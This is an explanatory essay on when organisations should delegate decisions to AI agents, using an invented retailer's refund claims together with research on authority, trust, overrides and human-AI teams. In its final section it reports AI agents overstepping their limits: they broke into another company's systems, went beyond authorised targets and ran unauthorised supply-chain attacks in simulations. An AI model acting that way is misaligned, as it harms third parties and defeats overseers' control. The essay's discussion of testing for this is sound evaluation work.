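# Trust, delegation and letting go of control when organisations use AI

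## What delegation, trust and control mean, and what is in dispute

Delegation means giving a person or system the right to decide or act, while the giver stays answerable for the result. Organisations depend on it. A board delegates to a chief executive, a hospital to the doctor on duty, and a shop to the clerk at the returns desk. Some organisations now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems.

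An organisation that delegates decisions to an AI agent has to settle which decisions the agent may take, what would justify trusting it with them, and which of the surrounding approvals and management layers the organisation can do without. People disagree sharply about the last of these, partly because they use the key words differently. "Trust" can mean a feeling, a quality or a habit, and "control" can mean the power to give orders or the work of checking the results. The example used here is an invented retailer that handles 10,000 refund claims a month. All figures about it are illustrative.

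### One refund, three arrangements

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer that a $60 coffee grinder came with a cracked jar, and asks for her money back.

If the retailer uses AI for advice, a model reads the customer's message, examines the photograph and recommends a refund. A clerk then decides whether to pay it, and he may disagree with the recommendation.

Fixed automation follows a rule, such as paying any claim under $75 on an item delivered in the last thirty days and sending the rest to a clerk. A person makes this decision too, but she makes it in advance when she writes the rule, so the software only has to apply it.

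Under delegation, an AI agent decides how to handle the claim. It may ask for a second photograph, check the carrier's record, or find that this customer has reported three cracked jars since spring. It may offer a spare jar or pay the claim. Nobody at the retailer has decided this case, either in advance or on the day, but the retailer is still responsible for the outcome.

The same model could be used in both the advice arrangement and the delegated one. The arrangements differ in who has the right to settle the claim, so a firm cannot tell from a system's abilities whether it has delegated anything.

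Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from the company that makes Claude, separates agents from scripts in much the same way. An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, while a script follows fixed steps. In the post's example, a traveller asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, an error that would have stopped a simple script. Claude does not know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it asks whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

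*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also reserves the word "delegation" for tasks above the level that a software subroutine would handle. Splitting a job into pieces counts as delegation only if authority and responsibility are assigned too. The framework includes accountability in what is transferred, which is hard to take literally with software, since a customer with a complaint will bring it to the retailer and not to the agent. The retailer can, however, write a mandate, the written terms of a delegation: its purpose, the permitted actions, the limits, the cases to refer upwards and the grounds for withdrawal.

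### Who is entitled to decide, and who decides

The clerk who receives the AI's advice has the authority to decide, but he may not use it in practice. If he has forty seconds per claim and the recommendation is nearly always sensible, he will click "accept", and the model's recommendation will in effect determine the refund.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to go to whoever has the information. A superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims are not too far apart, she does best to approve what he proposes, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse. They call this rubber-stamping and argue that it is rational. They see it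 at every level of a company: shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

The model behind this is small enough to set out. The superior learns everything she needs with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* that climbs ever more steeply. The subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, he gets his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests coincide. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

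*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

The model applies only loosely to the retailer, because Aghion and Tirole had less routine choices in mind. In this illustration, a supervisor must approve all 10,000 claims but has time to investigate only 500 properly, so *E* is 0.05. The agent establishes the facts in nine claims out of ten, so *e* is 0.9. The supervisor signs off every payment, but she decides only 500 claims on her own knowledge and approves 8,550 on the agent's word. The remaining 950 wait because neither of them knows enough.

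If the supervisor looks harder, each unit she adds to *E* gains her (1 − *e·α*)·*B*, before subtracting the effort of checking. If *α* is 0.8, again for illustration, she gains 0.6*B* when the agent understands half the claims and only 0.28*B* when it understands nine in ten. She gains less from checking a better agent, so a sensible supervisor checks it less. This should concern anyone who relies on her signature as a safeguard, because she would check less even if she weren't lazy.

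This does require the retailer to know *α*, the degree of shared interest. Aghion and Tirole take it as given, though they mention that a superior might raise it through recruitment, training and rules. With a new AI agent, *α* may well be the number she is least sure of, and if she overestimates it, she will check too little.

Real authority also shifts downwards, while the formal right stays where it was, when a superior has too many subordinates, decisions are urgent, rules are lenient, or oversight is split among several bosses. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the document if they get involved only once it arrives. An employee who first sees an agent's work when it is finished is in a similar position.

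Handing over the formal right as well has two main benefits in their model. The subordinate works harder at finding things out, because nobody can overrule him afterwards, and he is more willing to take the job. The drawback is that the superior loses control over the choice. This trade-off changes when the subordinate is software. Reversing a refund agent's decisions does not reduce its effort, so the gain in initiative mostly disappears, although reversals may discourage the staff who configure it. The retailer gains by saving human time and reducing delay, which is a different argument for delegation from the one management writers have long made about people.

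Two common phrases describe who holds the formal right to decide, but not who has real authority. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the system's decision before it takes effect, so the $60 waits in a queue until the clerk approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in, so the $60 goes out and the clerk can halt the next payment or try to recover this one.

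Products combine in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. Anthropic lets users choose whether each type of action runs freely, needs approval or is blocked. The company reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests when a task takes dozens of steps. Its coding tool, Claude Code, therefore has a mode that puts the user in the loop at the start, to review and approve the whole plan, and then on the loop, able to interrupt at any point while the agent works through it.

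### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust becomes relevant when the supervisor stops checking. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them.

They trace judgements of trustworthiness to three qualities. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a clerk who is excellent at damage claims may be hopeless with suspected fraud. Benevolence is the other party's wish to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable, and it shows in whether deeds match words. A shortfall in any one of the three can undermine trust even if the other two are present. Because ability is specific to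 a domain, the question "Do you trust them?" needs to specify what they are trusted to do.

Trust in this sense is an attitude, and it carries no risk until a manager acts on it by handing over the account or the payment system. Mayer and colleagues propose that people take that step when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, and that the outcome affects how they later judge the other party. They count monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking the risk. By that measure, a retailer that rechecks every refund does not yet depend on its agent.

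Mayer and colleagues confined their definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain without trusting it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, widened the idea to include machines that act on a person's behalf, and adapted the three qualities to fit. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether the way it works suits the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning what the designers built it for and whether the present use falls within that. This last match is the loosest because it moves goodwill from the machine to its makers, which was reasonable for an autopilot but fits less well for an agent that chooses how to reach a goal.

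An AI agent's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that justify trusting it: competence, pursuit of the intended goal, honest reporting and staying within its mandate. The people around an agent can trust it when it lacks these qualities, or distrust it when it has them.

Reliance is what people actually do with a system's output, which can differ from how much they say they trust the system. Lee and See stress this distinction because behaviour also depends on workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching the automation on. A refund clerk who has little trust in the AI's recommendations may still accept every one when the workload is heavy.

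Lee and See describe good trust as calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation went wrong, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Trust also needs what Lee and See call specificity, which means matching it to each part of a system. Suppose a refund agent handles broken goods well and missing parcels badly. A supervisor who trusts it as a whole has roughly the right amount of trust overall, but too little for broken goods and too much for missing parcels.

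People who are suspicious of automation are not necessarily better at catching its failures, so they may not be the best choice to oversee it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what they see, but they offer this as something to investigate, and the result comes from a single laboratory study.

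### What bureaucratic control is for

Organisations use rules where people do not trust, or cannot tell whether they should. Bureaucratic control is control through rules, required approvals, records and layers of management. The classic account is the German sociologist Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921 and 1922. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) summarise his model as a hierarchy of trained professionals who are appointed on merit, follow rules and treat cases impersonally. Weber meant the model as an ideal type, a deliberately pure description to compare with real offices.

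Weber thought bureaucracy useful, though the word is now mostly a term of abuse. One reason was its effectiveness, including its precision, speed, continuity and knowledge of the files. In a 1909 speech (*Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*), he likened its technical superiority to that of the machine over the handworker. But in the same speech he objected to treating faultless administration as the highest and only goal.

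His other reason was that rules limit the power of superiors as well as subordinates. *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (Weber, 1922) describes how regular disciplinary procedures remove a superior's arbitrary power over the officials below. At the retailer, a written refund policy means that two customers with the same cracked jar get the same answer, that the reason is kept on file, and that a supervisor cannot sack the clerk on a whim for paying the refund.

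Trust and bureaucratic control can partly substitute for each other. Mayer and colleagues write that trust has to replace supervision in self-directed teams because managers can no longer watch everyone directly. Lee and See argue more generally that trust lets an organisation replace fixed procedures and reporting lines with expectations about goals. *Trusting Automation*, a later review by Chiou and Lee (2023), frames the subject around two trends, flatter hierarchies and more capable automation.

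Controls can substitute for trust, but Mayer and colleagues also saw that strong controls can stop trust from forming, because observers attribute good behaviour to the controls. A year of correct refunds under compulsory approval therefore gives the retailer little evidence of what the agent would do without it.

### How far delegation has gone

Most of the available figures are AI companies' reports about themselves or their customers. They show that delegation is growing fast from a low base and that people are still closely involved.

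Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of the business use it sampled from its programming interface, which firms use to build Claude into their own software, was automated. In automated use, the user hands over a task rather than working through it with the model. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the share was about 50%, and by that November Anthropic found that collaborative use there was again more common than automated use. These figures are over a year old and cover only one company's early-adopting customers. The 77% figure also overstates delegation in the sense used here, because automation includes tasks that involve no important decision, such as sorting refund emails into folders.

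AI laboratories have gone further in delegating their own work. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a June 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck inside the company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. The figure is Anthropic's own rating, produced with its own models.

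In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that by the company's own figures over half of its successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention. Because that figure covers only successful tasks, the share of all attempts that succeeded without intervention must be lower than half, perhaps much lower.

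### The dispute

People can draw opposite conclusions from these figures. If human review is now the slowest part of the process, one can conclude that it should be removed, or that reviewers still do something the agents cannot.

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against intermediate layers of management in 2025, in a passage quoted in an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In his account, a chief executive's order now passes down a chain of managers and loses some fidelity at each step. He expects that with AI agents, the order will reach thousands or millions of them at once and intact. Some companies are acting on related ideas. The payments firm Block, for example, plans to replace management layers. In Ball's picture, the executive gives up the layers of managers but gains command. It is a separate proposal for the executive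 to let go more fully and also stop approving what the agents do, and people often argue for one proposal with reasons that support only the other.

The essay rejects the picture of bureaucracy behind Ball's argument, because carrying out orders is only part of what an administration does. Officials at every level also trade off aims that can't be measured on a common scale. In the United States, for example, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, the essay adds that much coordination happens through mutual adjustment, without central direction. Its examples come mainly from government. A refund desk is simpler, but even there a clerk who sees forty cracked jars in a week may make a call that isn't on any process chart, to tell the buyer about the supplier.

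People who favour letting go of control argue that keeping it blocks the benefit of using AI, because an agent that must wait for approval can work only as fast as the person who approves its work.

People who favour keeping control say that organisations need it to benefit from AI safely, because approvals and organisational layers do work that people notice only when it stops.

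## Choosing which decisions to hand to an AI system

How much control an organisation can give up depends on the decision. The retailer might let an agent settle the claim for the cracked coffee-grinder jar but want a person to settle a claim for a £1,500 dining set. Six tests help tell such cases apart.

### The tests, in order

The first consideration is what an error would cost. If the agent pays a false claim, the retailer loses the price of the goods, and if it refuses a genuine one, the retailer may lose the customer. The average loss is a good enough guide for thousands of small claims, but a poor one when a single bad decision could do serious damage. For example, if a customer asks for a refund because her heater caught fire and the agent handles her message as routine, the retailer could lose far more than the price of the heater.

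The choice should also depend on whether anyone can undo the error. The retailer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused, though late, but it will rarely get money back from a fraudster. Wrongly refusing is therefore the safer mistake only if wronged customers complain, and some of them will shop elsewhere instead.

The retailer also has to be able to check the result without too much time or expense. Anyone can compare a refund with the order in a few seconds. Finding out whether the jar was already cracked when it arrived is much harder, but unless someone does, the retailer won't know how often its agent is wrong.

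Frequent decisions are better candidates for delegation than rare ones because they spread the cost of setting up the agent and produce a longer record to judge it by. An agent that makes only twelve decisions in a year and gets them all right could still have a true error rate as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But when decisions are frequent, a flaw in the agent repeats in every similar case, while twenty clerks tend to make different mistakes.

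The choice also depends on private knowledge. A clerk may know that the courier's depot flooded on Tuesday, or may hear something in a customer's voice on the telephone. If that knowledge improves decisions, the retailer loses it by delegating, unless the clerk can type it into the system.

Finally, the people affected may have a claim to a human decision, even where the machine would decide more accurately. The law forbids some fully automated decisions, but people can have this claim even where no law grants it. Before the retailer accuses a customer of fraud, she can reasonably expect to explain herself to a person who can accept an explanation that nobody foresaw.

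Tomašev and colleagues' delegation framework classifies tasks by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Criticality covers how important the task is and how severe a failure would be. They want tighter authority over irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email or deleting a database, than over reversible ones, such as drafting the email or flagging a database entry. The delegator needs little trust in whoever does an easily verified task, but needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight when the task is hard to verify. Contextuality is how much background information the task requires and how sensitive that information is, and they treat it largely as a privacy risk. Subjectivity matters because a person has to define success when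 it is a matter of taste.

The list partly overlaps with the six tests. It leaves out how often a decision recurs, and it could cover a customer's claim to a human decision only under "constraints", meaning the operational, ethical or legal boundaries of the task.

The framework also has a rule, which Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", for tasks that fail the checking test. A delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splits it into smaller pieces until each one matches an available check. The claim on the dining set would become four questions: whether the set arrived, whether the photograph shows the damage described, whether the warranty covers it, and whether the customer is telling the truth. The agent could take the first three, but a person would keep the fourth because the customer's honesty would still be hard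 to verify even if that question were split further.

When a task is short, predictable and unimportant, negotiating, specifying and verifying it can take more effort than it is worth, so Tomašev and colleagues would have the delegator simply carry it out. They also note that rigorously monitoring an AI system on high-consequence work may cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

### The cost comparison

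Most of these tests feed into one sum. A firm should delegate a class of decisions if

*AI error rate × loss per error + AI cost per decision*

is lower than the same sum for a person. Reversibility lowers the loss per error, because the firm can repair part of the damage. Private knowledge lowers the person's error rate. Checking and frequency determine whether the firm knows the error rates at all. A claim to a human decision stays outside the sum and can overrule it.

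The retailer sells in several currencies but keeps its books in pounds. It divides its claims into ordinary and large ones, with these illustrative figures:

| Class of claim | Who decides | Error rate | Loss per error | Cost per decision | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Person | 4% | £40 | £3.00 | £4.60 |
| Ordinary | AI | 3% | £40 | £0.10 | £1.30 |
| Large | Person | 3% | £1,500 | £15.00 | £60.00 |
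| Large | AI | 6% | £1,500 | £0.10 | £90.10 |

On an ordinary claim, the person's errors cost an average of £1.60 and her time costs £3. The AI's errors cost £1.20 and running it costs 10p, so the retailer should delegate these claims and save £3.30 on each. On a large claim, the AI saves £14.90 in labour but adds £45 in errors, so the retailer should keep those with its staff. Delegating one large claim would cancel the savings from about nine ordinary ones.

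With the other illustrative figures fixed, the AI could get 11.25% of ordinary claims wrong, nearly three times the person's rate, before the person became the cheaper choice. This is because the labour saving would cover the cost of the extra mistakes. On large claims, the AI would be cheaper only if its error rate fell below about 4%, which is still slightly worse than the person's 3%. A manager who requires the AI to match a person's accuracy everywhere therefore needs a reason beyond this cost comparison, though she may have a good one.

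The 10p is also too low, since it covers only the running of the model. The retailer must also pay for set-up, monitoring and complaint handling. Delegation saves money only if these add less than £3.30 per ordinary claim. That margin is comfortable at high volume but could disappear quickly at low volume.

A firm can also delegate a decision partially. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the AI's authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated reference process, and adjusts the weight as it gathers evidence about the AI. For example, if the AI proposes a £300 partial refund on a scratched table and the retailer's standard tariff gives £200, a weight of 0.25 on the AI means the customer gets £225. Dixon tested the approach on simulations and replayed market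 data, where decisions are about quantities. The approach is less useful when the retailer must either accept or reject a claim.

### When people overrule the system

Managers often defend keeping a decision by saying that their staff have information the system lacks. Staff do have such information, but they also have favourites, moods and mistaken hunches, and a single override doesn't show which of these led to it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) provides a way to separate informed overrides from the rest by examining many of them together.

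One study covered 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or answering calls. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could ignore it. The firms cared a great deal about turnover because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first weeks in paid training. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

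In one model of hiring, a manager values a candidate at *(1 − k)·a + k·b*, where *a* is the candidate's worth to the firm, *b* is whatever else appeals to the manager, including traits he mistakes for ability, and *k* is the weight he puts on *b*. If *k* is zero, he overrules the hiring test only when he has learned something useful in the interview, so even frequent overrides should improve his hires. If *k* is high, he also overrules the test often, but his hires get worse.

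Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided the total by the maximum possible for that applicant pool. On average, the 445 managers, who made about 91,000 hires, made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time. Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Passed-over green applicants stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed roughly 12% longer. Passed-over green applicants also stayed 4% longer than yellow ones, but that estimate was too noisy to rely on.

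The study was not an experiment, and Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers. Some apparent exceptions may therefore be cases where a green applicant turned down an offer, although the result held in pools with many green applicants. They also warn against applying the result to skilled or team work, where a manager's impressions may be more useful. The software was a scored questionnaire, which is very different from a current AI agent.

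Later work on bail supports the finding but qualifies it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that when researchers gave a statistical model additional information, it predicted the decisions of the outperforming judges better and those of the underperforming judges worse. The better judges may therefore be picking out relevant signals that the others miss, though the sample was only 62 judges.

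Discretion looks better in college advising. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which researchers estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports suggestive but not confirmatory evidence that such discretion helps students do better. Advisers can ask students questions. The hiring managers also interviewed candidates, but they generally did not supervise them afterwards, so they had fewer chances to discover their mistakes.

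A firm can therefore test the claim that its staff know things the system doesn't. The retailer can record each time a clerk overrules a recommendation, follow up what happened, and compare clerks. If the bail results are any guide, it will find a few clerks whose overrides are worth having and many whose overrides are not, a difference that an average over all clerks would hide.

### Whether people and AI do better together

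Many managers avoid choosing between a person and an AI by giving the decision to both, hoping to get the best of each. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two combined. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium.

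The person and the AI together did better than the person alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. On average, the experimenters would therefore have had better results by using only the stronger of the two.

The average combines gains and losses. When the person was better alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. They hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. In over 95% of the systems they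 analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results depended largely on how well people judged when to ignore it.

The 2024 analysis mostly covers systems that predate generative AI, which produces text, images or code and now powers most agents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. In October 2026 they found much the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could support the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Those experiments can show that the AI helped people, but not whether adding a person improved on the AI's own results.

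AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new analysis. The authors reviewed only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The agreement with the earlier result is still some evidence in the new analysis's favour, because the earlier team did that work by conventional means on a different set of studies.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) dispute the pessimistic reading. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis to see what chance participants had to learn. The typical study gave people one session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.12,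 and without it the combination tended to fall short, by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice, with the combination 0.30 ahead with feedback and 0.31 behind without it.

These are correlations between studies, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that no study in the set had varied feedback experimentally. But their objection is a good one, and averaging more studies does not resolve it. If most of the newer experiments also don't tell people about their mistakes, *AutoAnalysis* would produce a low figure again for the same reason. Organisations should ask whether their own staff get feedback. A refund clerk seldom learns that a claim she approved was false, or that a customer she refused was honest. Unless the retailer arranges for her to find out, she is closer to the participants who got no feedback.

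Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having both make the same decision. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to support a conclusion. By October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had enough studies to find that some division of labour was associated with better results, both in comparison with people alone and in comparison with whichever of the two performed better alone. They call this finding exploratory because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

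For the retailer, the evidence supports the same choice as the cost comparison. The AI working alone handles ordinary claims better than a clerk working alone, so involving a clerk in every one is likely to worsen the results as well as raise costs. Whether an occasional reviewer is worth paying for is a separate calculation. A person working alone does better than the AI on large claims, so the AI's advice has the best chance of improving her decisions there, especially if it handles the parts of the claim that someone can verify.

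### What the error rate leaves out

All of these comparisons depend on how someone defines an error, and the definition may omit what matters most. A firm can lower its measured error rate while treating some customers unfairly, ignoring unusual circumstances or giving up an aim that nobody wrote down. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually judged human-AI teams by short-term performance on a task rather than by what happened to patients. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly limit their 2024 conclusion to the dimensions of performance that researchers chose to study.

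The problem can arise even with simple decisions such as refunds. Suppose the agent's 3% error rate on ordinary claims consists of 2% for most customers and 12% for the one in ten who write in a second language. For that tenth, the agent's expected cost is £4.90 a claim, against £4.60 for a person who errs equally often with everyone, even though the agent is cheaper overall. The retailer's figures also include only its own losses, so they may leave out the annoyance of an honest customer who never comes back.

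Defenders of measurement reply that omissions are a reason to measure more, and that human discretion needs the same scrutiny. Hoffman and colleagues tested whether managers were trading length of service for productivity. In the six firms for which they had data on output per hour, they found no sign that exceptions raised it. Angelova and colleagues assessed fairness as well as accuracy, and most judges' overrides did not perform well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities in pretrial detention, and laboratory evidence that seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk relative to other considerations. If so, keeping a person in charge of an algorithm's output does not guarantee that she will protect the aims the algorithm leaves out.

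The reply works against anyone who assumes human judgement is fair, but it is weaker where people disagree about the aim itself. *Discretion in the Loop* points out that discretion raises questions of institutional values as well as effectiveness, and a college may want its advisers to know their students whether or not this raises the pass rate. A sensible rule for the retailer is to ask anyone who appeals to an unmeasured aim to say what it is. If the aim is equal treatment, the retailer can compare error rates between groups before it delegates. If the aim is to give customers accused of dishonesty a hearing from a person, error rates can't settle the matter, and the retailer has to decide whether it owes them that hearing.

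### What people want to delegate and what they want to keep

People's stated preferences are some guide to where they would ask for a human decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults, who were asked how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. Each person rated one scenario from each area on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task).

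Travel scored highest, at 2.40, followed closely by communication at 2.37. Workplace tasks scored 1.96, physical health 1.95, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51. People were divided on personal finance, where they would have handed over the entire task in 17% of answers and none of it in 18.7%. Across all areas, they chose complete delegation in 15% of answers and no delegation in 16%.

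In a study by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the AI had the strongest association with wanting to delegate to it. People who expected savings or had already used AI for the same task also wanted to delegate more, while those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Privacy concerns varied a good deal between areas but predicted little after accounting for the other factors. On average, people trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) and a human-AI team (3.43) about equally, and an AI agent alone somewhat less (3.02).

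Participants open to some automation also described how they wanted the AI to work. In two-thirds of the usable answers they asked for help or collaboration, in nearly half they asked the AI to carry out the task, and in about a quarter they asked for both. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this preference "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the consequential decisions. Yet participants explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say in only 8.8% of the answers. The survey doesn't show whether most people take that right for granted or care about it less than the term "bounded autonomy" suggests.

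The sample leans towards people who are comfortable with AI, since all of them had used it and 62% had a positive view of it. They were also judging imagined agents that had not yet made a mistake with their money. For an organisation, the survey's largest gap is that it asked people about delegating their own tasks. Someone who would happily let an agent book her flights may feel differently when an airline's agent refuses her compensation. The retailer would learn more by asking customers whose claims it has turned down whether they wanted a person to decide, and whether they would have waited three more days for one.

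## Finding out whether the system deserves trust

The cost comparison gave the retailer's agent an error rate of 3% on ordinary claims. Someone has to measure that rate, and a supplier cannot provide it because it depends on the retailer's own goods, customers and rules. Published test scores are a poor substitute and can be hard to interpret. A system card is the safety report that accompanies a model. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, two Stanford researchers complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that its system card gave barely any details about an internal test of how often the model made things up. They said the card left out even the number of test items. Later that month OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the earlier run.

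So the retailer has to do its own testing, and it needs to know more than how often the agent gets the refund right.

### What to test

The retailer should first measure the system's accuracy on its own claims, broken down by type of claim and group of customer. It should also count serious errors separately from ordinary ones, because a single error rate would give the same weight to wrongly paying for a coffee grinder and filing a report of a burning heater under "damaged goods".

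It is harder to observe whether the agent is pursuing the intended goal. A workable test is whether it asks when it can't tell what the retailer wants. The tester takes a batch of claims, removes a necessary fact from some of them, and counts how often the agent goes ahead when a fact is missing and how often it stops when nothing is missing. Both counts are necessary because an agent that asks about every claim never goes ahead wrongly but is useless. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing. The company reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. That is encouraging, though it doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments. Anthropic also says that there is no rigorous standard test of how reliably agents flag uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies the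 tests companies run on their own systems.

Honest reporting is easier to test than it sounds, because the retailer can compare the agent's account of a claim with records the agent didn't write, such as the payment log and the outgoing mail. It can also create an obstacle, such as taking the courier's tracking page offline, and see whether the agent reports that it never checked the delivery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind, with a broken search tool, in its chapter on deceiving users. It covers obeying restrictions in a separate chapter.

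To find out whether an agent stays within its mandate, the tester has to give it a reason to exceed it. A claim that the agent can settle only by going over its payment limit, or by opening a file it has no permission to read, might provide one. OpenAI built a test on this principle after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it faced a difficult or impossible task without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

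The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a less reassuring result from a different set-up. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. Both sets of results can be right, but a buyer who had seen only the 0% from OpenAI's test would have expected the model to stay within bounds in situations the test didn't cover.

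### From old claims to live ones

The easiest way to start is to test the agent on claims the retailer has already settled. The retailer gives the agent each file as it stood when the claim arrived, without the clerk's notes or the outcome, and compares the agent's answer with the clerk's.

However, the clerks' decisions are sometimes wrong too. Suppose that clerks err on 4% of ordinary claims and the agent on 3%, as in the illustrative figures, that each claim is either paid or refused, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Agent and clerk will then disagree on about 6.8% of claims, and the clerk will be wrong in more than half of those cases. If the retailer counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake, the agent's error rate will appear more than twice as high as it is. Someone has to re-examine the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent, and should also check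 a sample of the agreements, since clerk and agent can make the same mistake.

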